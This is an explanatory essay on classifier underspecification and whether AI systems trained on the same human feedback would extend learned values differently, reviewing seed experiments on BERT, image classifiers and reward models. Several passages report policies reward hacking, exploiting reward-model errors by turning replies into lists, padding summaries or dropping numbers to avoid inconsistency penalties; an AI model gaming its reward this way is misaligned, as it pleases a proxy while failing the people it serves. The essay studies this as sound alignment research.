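# Classifier underspecification and the extrapolation of learned human values: where the comparison holds and where it fails

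## What classifier underspecification is and how it is applied to human values

A procedure for training machine learning models is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the data its developers check them on but behave differently on other data. Most of the evidence for underspecification comes from classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, for example by labeling a photograph as a dog or judging that one sentence contradicts another. The idea also bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. If equally good classifiers disagree on unfamiliar inputs, then AI systems that have learned human values equally well from the same people might disagree about options that no human has ever faced. How good that comparison is depends on the details of both cases, starting with how training works.

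### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a classifier, developers collect training data, which consists of inputs labelled with the correct answers. A learning algorithm runs through these examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This measure of error is the objective function. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the objective function as expressing how good a model is at reaching a goal that humans have specified. If the developers want something that neither the data nor the objective function registers, training favours it only by luck or through the design of the model.

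Developers also set aside some of the data before training. A model could score perfectly on its training data by memorising them, so developers judge it by its score on the held-out data. The split is random, so both sets come from the same distribution, and a good held-out score shows only that the model will do well on more data from that distribution. It does not guarantee that the model will do well on inputs unlike the training data, which are called off-distribution.

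Two runs of the same training usually produce different models because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. One number, the random seed, fixes these arbitrary choices. Varying only the seed is useful to researchers because any resulting difference between the models is something the data and the model's design left open.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict words in very large amounts of text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that uses chosen examples or feedback to turn the base model into a classifier or a chatbot. Many fine-tuning runs with different seeds can start from the same base model, in which case they share all of their pretraining.

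AI systems can learn human values from examples in the same way. *Measuring and forecasting risks*, an outline of research priorities, says that AI systems will probably need reward models because nobody can write out everything that people care about. Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score how much people would prefer an output. Typically, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then fine-tune the AI system towards outputs that score highly. People can only compare the outputs they are shown. Value extrapolation is the extension of learned value judgments to options that the training data do not cover. The extreme case is an unprecedented option, a possible outcome or action that no human has faced or judged.

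### Equal-fit models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification for a whole pipeline, meaning the training data, the form of the model and the learning algorithm with all its settings. Write F for the set of functions, or predictors, that the form of the model allows, and P for the distribution from which both the training data and the held-out data come. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss on fresh draws from P:

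R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how bad the output f(X) is when the right answer is Y. The set F* contains the predictors whose risk is close to the lowest attainable and about the same. A pipeline is underspecified if F* has many members that the pipeline could return. These are equal-fit models. A held-out score cannot separate them, because it estimates R(f), and R(f) is what they have in common.

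This can be harmless, as when two members of F* are the same function with the weights arranged differently. It is a problem when members of F* give different outputs off-distribution, because a pipeline that selects only on risk will return an arbitrary one, even if F* contains a model that would do everything its developers hoped for.

Models also fail off-distribution for reasons unrelated to underspecification. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list poorly curated data and prediction problems that do not match the application among the well-known causes. In a structural failure, the best-fitting model is itself wrong. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink carried real information about the label, so any model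 with the lowest possible risk had to use it, although photographs in a clinic would have no ink. Retraining with a new seed would not help, because the next model would use the ink too. Under underspecification, training runs that differ only in their seed can produce some models with the flaw and others without it.

The remedies also differ. Forcing a model to ignore the ink lowers its accuracy on the training distribution, whereas picking a better member of F* does not, since all members score alike there. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example from a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. When they retrained it without the time stamps, which some versions relied on too heavily, it did just as well on held-out data.

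### Two features that always occur together

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate underspecification. Suppose that each input has two features, x1 and x2, and that the model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2. In all the training data, x1 = x2, and the correct answer is that shared value. On the input (3, 3), the model outputs 3(w1 + w2), which is right exactly when w1 + w2 = 1. Every pair of weights with that sum therefore fits perfectly, both on the training data and on any amount of held-out data from the same source. But on the input (1, 0), the model outputs w1, which can be any number. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 5) all fit the training data, yet on this input they give 1, 0 and −4.

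The learning algorithm settles on one pair of weights, which depends on where training starts. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its feature. Because the features are equal, both weights always change by the same amount, so the difference between them, d, keeps its starting value. Training therefore ends with w1 = (1 + d)/2. The random seed sets the starting weights, so it also determines how the trained model scores the new point. A run that starts from weights (0.3, −0.1) has d = 0.4 and scores the point 0.7, while a run that starts from (−0.2, 0.4) has d = −0.6 and scores it 0.2.

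A large F* does not by itself mean that separate runs will differ. If every run starts with both weights very close to zero, the algorithm brings w1 close to 0.5 each time, even though the data constrain w1 no more than before.

The two features could represent two goods, with x1 as how much friendship a person feels they have and x2 as how much they really have. If people judge many lives in which the two match, their judgments determine the value of the pair but not the value of (1, 0), the life of someone who feels surrounded by friends and has none. Of the models that fit these judgments equally well, one rates that life as highly as real friendship, one rates it as worthless, and the one with weights (−4, 5) rates it as very bad. Real data are seldom this clean. Felt and real friendship sometimes differ, and in this two-feature model a single labelled case of (1, 0) would determine both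 weights.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a practical problem of the same kind in forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. In the simplest standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. But the first epidemic would peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. In their simulation, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started. In an epidemic, a few more weeks of data show which forecast was right.

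### Stress tests

Held-out data cannot distinguish between models that fit it equally well, so researchers run stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check a stated expectation about a model's behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues use stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests.

A stratified test splits a labelled test set by some feature, such as the patients' skin type, and compares accuracy between the parts. A shifted test measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with artificial snow or scans from a camera that was not in the training data. Both tests need correct labels, because accuracy is agreement with labels. Adding artificial snow to a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, so the original label can be reused, but somebody has to label pictures from a new source.

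A contrastive test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output and checks whether the output stays the same. For the kidney model, D'Amour and colleagues shifted patients' records to a different time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seed both changed their predictions, one far more than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped did so in only one of the models. A contrastive test doesn't need labels for individual inputs, but it does need agreement about which changes should make no difference, and even that agreement may not exist for human values.

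### Image classifiers and BERT

Two groups of researchers measured the effect around 2020, on models that are small and old by 2026 standards. The comparison with human values starts from their results.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs the runs averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. The lower average shows only that the models handle pixelated images poorly, but the larger spread is a sign of underspecification, because runs that scored almost equally on the held-out photographs differed much more on the pixelated ones.

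They then took a larger model, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times from one saved copy, varying the seed and how the new starting weights were drawn. The 30 resulting models averaged 86.2% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. When the contrast was changed, they averaged 46.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so sharing a pretrained starting point had not removed the variation between them.

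McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already found a wider spread in language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out sentence pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the pairs.

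The stress test used pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, though the second does not follow. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On such subject-object swaps, accuracy across runs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best run was only moderately better than chance. A model could do well on the familiar data either by tracking who did what to whom or by assuming that a sentence follows if it uses the same words, and the data did too little to favour one method over the other.

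The spread was also uneven, with the runs reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. Some of that agreement was on wrong answers, so agreement between seeds does not show that an answer is right. Given a passive sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly every run concluded that the senators had helped the managers, and no run scored above 4% on such cases.

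Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, later examined the layers of these models. They took the ten runs with the best scores on the word-overlap cases and the ten with the worst, and joined the early layers of one run to the late layers of another. Joins low in the network hardly reduced accuracy. Joins in the last quarter reduced it a lot when the two runs came from different groups, but hardly at all when they came from the same group. So the runs had learned much the same features in their early layers and differed near the output. Brown and colleagues could detect this with familiar sentences alone, although they had needed the stress test to know which runs to compare.

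McCoy and colleagues guessed that runs would vary still more if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues repeated it with a larger version of BERT, pretraining five models from scratch and fine-tuning each one 20 times. Held-out accuracy on the familiar kind of text stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Stress-test accuracy varied far more, and on many of the tests it depended noticeably on which pretrained model a run had started from.

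### How much of the spread is noise

A test set is a finite sample, so some of the variation in accuracy between seeds is luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Jordan then split the test pictures into halves. The best run on one half did no better than average on the other, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

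The arithmetic behind this is short. On a test set of n examples, the variance in error rate between runs is, in expectation,

(1 − 1/n)·V + (1/n)·U.

Here V is the variance between runs in the true error rate, meaning the rate on an infinitely large test set, and U is the variance between runs in whether a single example is classified correctly, averaged over examples. Only V reflects real differences in quality, and U contributes less to the measured variance as the test set grows. After subtracting U's contribution, Jordan found a true standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the test set. Picking the best-scoring of many trained copies therefore mostly selects a seed that happens to suit that test set.

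The models differed more off-distribution. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test set and 0.071 on a fresh set meant to match it. On three sets built to differ from the training data, the figures were 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257. These are real differences between models, and they appear on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues had seen the same pattern with ResNet-50. Chance alone could account for the spread on ImageNet (p = 0.203) but hardly for the spread on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in varied settings and positions (p = 0.002). Noise cannot explain the BERT result either. If errors were independent, a test of only 100 sentences would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points, but McCoy and colleagues measured 17.

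A quarter of a point is still a small difference, so Jordan's classifiers do behave almost alike on average, even off-distribution. But classifiers with similar averages can disagree on many individual pictures. On ObjectNet, two runs of ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy but gave different answers on about half of the pictures, compared with a quarter of the ordinary photographs of the same classes. Even on familiar data, Jordan found that multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 made two long CIFAR-10 training runs give different answers on 5.14% of test pictures, almost the same as the 5.19% for entirely different seeds. These disagreements hardly matter to someone who wants a low error rate, but they matter more to someone who must act on a model's answer in one particular case, such as a judgment about an unprecedented option.

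The same pattern appears in models newer than BERT. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six seeds of a language model adapted to recognise speech. Their word error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the fine-tuning seed, though randomness in how the model generates its answers may explain part of the gap. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the variation between its fine-tuning runs at roughly twice the sampling error usually quoted. There is still little evidence from large models, mostly because of the cost. *Planted in Pretraining,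 Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare, and uses three itself.

### The inference to human values

The step from classifiers to values is an argument by analogy. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay that compares visual recognition with ethical judgment in how training carries over to new cases, calls its own analogy loose. Laid out in full, the inference runs like this:

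1. Developers give AI systems their values by training them on human feedback.
2. Many models fit that feedback equally well, and these equal-fit models score some unprecedented options differently.
3. The seed and other arbitrary choices decide which equal-fit model a training run returns, so separate runs return models that differ on those options.
4. The differences are large enough to change what the systems do.
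5. Therefore AI systems trained on the same human feedback would extend human values differently to options nobody has faced.
6. No test available in advance shows which extension, if any, is the right one.
7. Therefore developers could not tell which of these systems to trust with such options.

The classifier experiments support the second and third premises for classifiers. For each premise, however, human values may differ from classifiers in a relevant way.

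Human feedback can be much richer than a classifier's labels. In BERT's fine-tuning data, each pair of sentences had one of three labels. A person can write a sentence that explains a judgment, and a developer can write a model spec, a document that states how the model should behave and often why. One such sentence may rule out far more candidate models than one label does, but it may rule out few if it can be read in several ways.

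The goods people care about may also not resemble x1 and x2. Pretraining text contains many stories and arguments about lives nobody has led, including lives with false friends, so feedback is not the only evidence that distinguishes candidate models. Human values might also be natural abstractions, concepts that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured, in which case training would seldom produce the odd members of F*. But in another respect, values could be harder to learn than the task in the BERT experiment, where English grammar determined the right answer to every stress-test question. If nothing in people's judgments so far determines the value of a new option, F* may contain no correct member for a better training method to find.

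Runs can also converge when the data allow different solutions, as the two-weight model does when it starts near zero. A shared base model might make learned values converge too, and so might scale. McCoy and colleagues note that people arrive at similar grammars although they hear quite different sentences as children, so at least one kind of learner converges. Comparing reward models that differ only in their seed would test whether values converge more directly than results on photographs do. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training's bias towards simple solutions does more to help intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations than to help good values carry over. However, it adds that the main obstacle is not that AI systems will misunderstand what their supervisors want. If that is right, separate runs could agree about what people want, and the danger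 would come from something else.

A classifier labels whatever input it receives, but a system that chooses by learned values searches for the option with the highest score, and that search may lead it to the options on which equally well-fitting models disagree most. A difference between models that lowers a classifier's performance by a quarter of a point might be serious in such a system, or it might not matter if the available options are much like those it learned from.

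The last difference is in testing. Every experiment described here relied on someone who knew the right label, or at least knew which changes to an input should not matter. For an unprecedented option, there may be no correct label that people agree on independently of the model. Without such a label, developers can't catch a bad extrapolation in the usual way, and it is also harder to say what would make an extrapolation bad.

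## Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the seed experiment on reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, training each model 25 times and changing only the seeds. Their experiment is still the closest thing to a direct test of the inference.

### Learning from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). People supply only picks between two answers, so training needs a rule that connects scores to picks. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A as

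P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The loss for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If B leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the person picked B and 1.31 when the person picked A.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 2 fit a set of picks exactly as well as scores of 101 and 102. More generally, if we add a constant C(x) to all of a reward model r's scores for each prompt x, the new model r(x, y) + C(x) has the same loss on every possible comparison, even if the constant differs between prompts. More comparisons would not determine C(x), because it cancels in each of them.

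This kind of underspecification is harmless if the reward model is only used to choose between answers to one prompt, since C(x) never changes which answer scores highest. It matters when comparing scores across prompts, or when combining several reward models by taking their median or lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, which fixes C(x). Because C(x) can otherwise differ between reward models, a raw difference in their scores is weak evidence that they learned different values.

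### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues built the reward models on T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters (weights). The pretraining seed set the starting weights and determined which sample of web text each model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

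The reward models learned three tasks. In the first, they learned from people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and in the second, from choices between replies by a chat assistant. The third task was to judge whether a summary of a news article is consistent with the article. Its training labels applied to single texts instead of pairs, so C(x) did not arise.

The 25 models in each group performed almost equally well on held-out data. For the news task, average accuracy rose from 86.7% at the smallest size to 91.3% at the largest, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.2 points. The table gives the figures for the two preference tasks. Its last two columns give the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same answer in a further test. In that test, another language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

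| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy (± standard deviation) | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Chat replies | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
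| Chat replies | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Chat replies | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Random picks would match on about 6% of prompts, so the models agree far more often than chance. But models fourteen times larger agreed with each other no more often. The gap between the last two columns narrows with size, but mainly because models that share a pretraining seed agree less often at larger sizes.

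### How much the disagreement matters

Two reward models can pick different answers that are both good, so a better measure is how they score each other's picks. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, a random answer scored 0.67 on average. When a reward model picked the best of 64, it gave its own pick 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave that pick 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. The gain over a random answer was therefore about 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. The same calculation gives between 74% and 81% for the other sizes and for the best of 32 chat replies. These reward models mostly agree about which answers are good but disagree about which is best.

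It is also unclear whether all of this disagreement is off-distribution. A reward model with 71% accuracy gets nearly three in ten comparisons wrong, so two such models could in principle disagree on more than half of the held-out pairs while scoring the same. Even with two candidate answers, models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers about a fifth of the time. Choosing among 16 candidates gives this ordinary disagreement more chances to appear.

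Reinforcement learning provides better evidence of a shift. It trains a language model, called the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with weight λ keeps the policy near its starting point, so a low λ lets it move further away. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the policy for Reddit summaries and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when λ was low, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Some of the fall may have occurred because training can make a policy's answers more alike, and therefore harder to rank. Still, the result fits the inference that human judgments constrain the reward models less as the answers move further from those that people judged.

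### What averaging repaired

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging the scores of a group of them, called an ensemble, should cancel many of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models that differed in their pretraining seed and ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They also combined scores using the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, but the plain mean usually did about as well as any of these.

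For Reddit summaries, when a single 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 answers, a still larger T5 reward model scored that answer above an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining seed and 90.0% for an ensemble with five pretraining seeds.

The effect was much larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. When a policy for chat replies was trained against a single 220-million-parameter reward model with λ = 0.1, the judge gave it an average score of 1.43. With λ = 0.025, the policy could exploit the reward model's errors more freely, and its score fell to −0.35. At the same λ, averaging over fine-tuning seeds gave a score of 0.04, and averaging over pretraining seeds gave 1.22. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the corresponding three scores were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. An arbitrary choice of pretraining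 seed can therefore make a policy much worse when the reward model is weak and λ is low, but the effect was much smaller at the largest model size in the study.

### Errors that every seed shares

Eisenstein and colleagues read through the policies' answers and found that, even with ensembles, they had drifted far from anything in the preference data in five ways. About 8% of the chat replies in that data were lists, among both preferred and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the answers from policies trained on three of the five ensemble members, and also from the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training turned this into a very strong preference. In the news task, policies learned to write short summaries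 without numbers, which every member of the ensemble rewarded because a summary that claims little is seldom inconsistent with the article.

These failures look more like the skin-cancer classifier's use of surgical ink, which a new seed would not have cured, than like underspecification.

A comparison between seeds cannot detect an error of this kind, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's score for an answer as its true quality plus an error. Suppose that the error of model j is c + u_j, where c is common to all J models and u_j belongs to model j alone, and that these parts are independent. Then

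variance of the average model's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement between the models = ((J − 1)/J)·Var(u).

The common error c does not appear in the second line. If five models have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08, but the variance of their average error is 1.02. If the two variances are exchanged, disagreement rises tenfold to 0.8 while the variance of the average error falls to 0.3, so the group that disagrees more has a more accurate average.

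No statistic computed from the models' scores can solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab show that adding any function h to the true quality and subtracting it from the models' common error leaves every score unchanged. The scores could therefore be the same whether all the models are right or all of them overrate lists. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the models or an assumption about how they err.

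Shared error may be large in practice. In one of their tests, averaging four learned judges reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would have. That figure is probably too low, because they measured error against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges being averaged.

If the reward models from every seed gave an unprecedented option the same rating, the inference to human values would fail for that option. But developers would still have no reason to trust the rating, because models can agree and be wrong, as nearly all the BERT runs were when they misread passive sentences in the same way.

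### A larger model in place of the true reward

Most of the figures for ensembles depend on a judge that is itself a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used a T5 judge trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it probably shared some of their faults. They therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse. When the ensembles selected the best of 32 chat replies, PaLM 2's ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

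The practice continues with newer models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which trains reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and treats the scores of a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If judges like these supplied the "true" reward, a reward model could do well by one and badly by the other.

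Mathematics problems have known answers, so Afrin and Shihab could check solutions directly instead of relying on a substitute. Averaging five reward models picked a correct solution out of 32 attempts for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single reward model did on average. At least one attempt was correct for roughly 37% of the problems, so averaging helped but left most of the error in place. The reward models and the model that wrote the solutions were all small.

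### Ten heads on one frozen model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, looked for disagreement between reward models while holding almost everything fixed. They partly trained Gemma-2B-IT, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, as a reward model on some 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze its weights and trained ten reward heads on top of it. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the frozen model's internal summary of a prompt and answer into a score.

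The ten heads often gave the same answer quite different scores. On four sets of test prompts, the variance between heads had a median above 3.8 and sometimes reached 10 or more. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, and in the Bradley-Terry formula a two-point gap between answers means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The constant C(x) could have caused part of the variance. But Banerjee and colleagues also subtracted each head's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one, which removes the constant, and the differences still varied substantially between heads.

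This doesn't yet show that the preference data allow so much disagreement between heads. With the features frozen, training a head is a simple problem with no separate local minima, and heads trained long enough would agree wherever the data constrain them. But these heads trained for only half a pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The optimiser, a version of Adam, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, which adds up to at most about 0.02 per weight over the whole run. Much of the spread may be left over from the random starting weights, as with the difference d in the two-weight model. Whether the heads are equal-fit models also depends on their held-out accuracy, which the variances don't measure.

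The disagreement between heads was useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the average of the ten heads. A larger reward model scored 29% of them below the original GPT-2. When the penalty for moving away from the original model grew with the variance between heads, only 5% scored below it. The average score barely changed between the two methods. Since the variances were mostly well above 1, the second method also penalised movement more heavily overall, and some of the improvement may have come from that alone.

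### Larger reward models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with separate pretraining seeds on reward models larger than 3 billion parameters. The obvious obstacle is again cost. More recent work on ensembles mostly keeps one pretrained model and varies small additions to it. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several such methods on the accuracy of the reward models and how well they estimate their own uncertainty. It finds that model size and the choice of starting model matter most. If so, an ensemble whose members all share a starting model leaves out one of the main sources of variation.

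Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models with up to 70 billion parameters and used several seeds. But their breakdown reports only the best run for each combination of base model and training data, which hides the spread between seeds. Their experiments also give evidence on whether differences between reward models carry over to policies. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. Among reward models that suited the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the resulting policies did about equally well on a set of nine standard tasks. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models. So reward models with very different measured accuracy can produce policies that perform about equally well, at least on tasks of that kind.

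All of these policies responded to ordinary requests. In the T5 experiments, the unfamiliar inputs were summaries that had grown too long and replies that had turned into lists, and a person reading them could still say what was wrong. The reward models extended preferences about how to write a summary or a chat reply. None of them scored a way of living that nobody has tried, and it is uncertain whether agreement between reward models with different seeds would be higher or lower on that than on the best of 16 summaries.

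## What a shared pretrained starting point settles and leaves open

A narrow classifier starts with little knowledge of its task, so its training data leave open many bad ways of getting the labels right. But before anyone trains a large language model on feedback, it has already learned to predict a vast amount of text about what people value, including advice columns, court judgments and novels in which someone finds out that their friends were false. It could hardly predict such text well without representing how people judge. Fine-tuning therefore only has to select the concept that the feedback is about from those the model already has, rather than build a concept of friendship out of labelled lives. On this view, fine-tuned models might differ in small ways, but each would have a sensible reading of what people meant, and odd models that fit the training data equally well, such as the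 one with weights (−4, 5), would never appear.

In the two-weight model, the life with false friends scores (1 + d)/2, where d is the difference between the starting weights. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights have the same d, so they all give that life the same score, whatever order the examples come in. The pretraining text may also have included enough lives with false friends to set d well. If people value only real friendship, such text would push d towards −1 and the score towards 0.

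But if the pretraining data also didn't determine d, the base model's value of d depends on its own seed, and every fine-tuned copy inherits that value. The copies would then agree perfectly on an arbitrary score. So the objection holds only if separate pretraining runs, as well as fine-tuning runs, give much the same result.

### Fine-tuning one base model several times

Even fine-tuning runs from the same base model don't always agree. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERTs from the same pretrained weights, and the models still differed on sentences with the subject and object swapped. Real networks are nonlinear, unlike the two-weight model, so the order of the examples can change where training ends. Fine-tuning also often adds new weights that start at random values, as it did for BERT.

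Models much larger than BERT can also vary between fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Two runs averaged about 76 on the paper's tests, and another averaged 68.7. The weak run left out the answer line that the scoring program looks for in 41% of cases, compared with 10% for one of the better runs. Much of the gap may therefore come from formatting errors rather than a different understanding of the questions.

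*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* comes closer to measuring values. It fine-tunes two small chat models on ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and measures how many of 440 unsafe instructions the models then carry out. The gap between the two seeds that scored 0.73 and 0.82 was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, so it overstates the typical effect of changing the seed.

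In all four pairings of model and dataset, the harmfulness score rose well above that of the starting model. When the smaller model trained on its own answers to the same questions instead of the datasets' answers, its scores were much lower. So whether the models became more harmful depended more on the training data than on the seed, though the seed affected the size of the increase.

### Pretraining the model again

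Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separated the two sources of variation. They pretrained BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia articles, varying only the starting weights and the order of the text. They then fine-tuned each base model five times per task and measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. The table shows some of the results. In both columns, the two models have different fine-tuning seeds.

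| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, familiar kind | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| The same task, with misleading word overlap | 88.3% | 81.9% |

On most familiar tasks, changing the pretraining seed lowered agreement by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The drop was 3.5 points for familiar sentence pairs and 6.4 points for pairs in which the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first. On these misleading pairs, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

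Models fine-tuned from the same base disagreed on 6.4% of familiar sentence pairs and 11.7% of misleading ones. When the pretraining seed also differed, these rates rose to 9.9% and 18.1%, an increase of about 55% in both cases. For this task, then, unfamiliar inputs increased disagreement from both sources without making the pretraining seed more important relative to the fine-tuning seed. On the misleading pairs, sharing a base model removed only about a third of the disagreement between fully separate runs.

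Pretraining mattered more in a test of gender stereotypes. Sellam and colleagues froze each of the 25 base models and trained small classifiers on top to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then tested the classifiers on sentences about 60 occupations and measured how closely each one's bias towards "he" or "she" tracked the real share of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy was nearly the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation between bias and the real shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

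Some of that range came from training the small classifiers. To find out how much, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five classifiers for each base model. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for random groups of five drawn across base models. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining. Freezing the base models probably contributed, because it left much less for fine-tuning to change.

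The stereotype was also fairly easy to reduce. After 50,000 more pretraining steps on text with the pronouns swapped, the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 and accuracy hardly changed. But the researchers knew what to look for, and they had employment statistics to compare the models with. With only the accuracy scores, they would have had no reason to prefer one base model to another.

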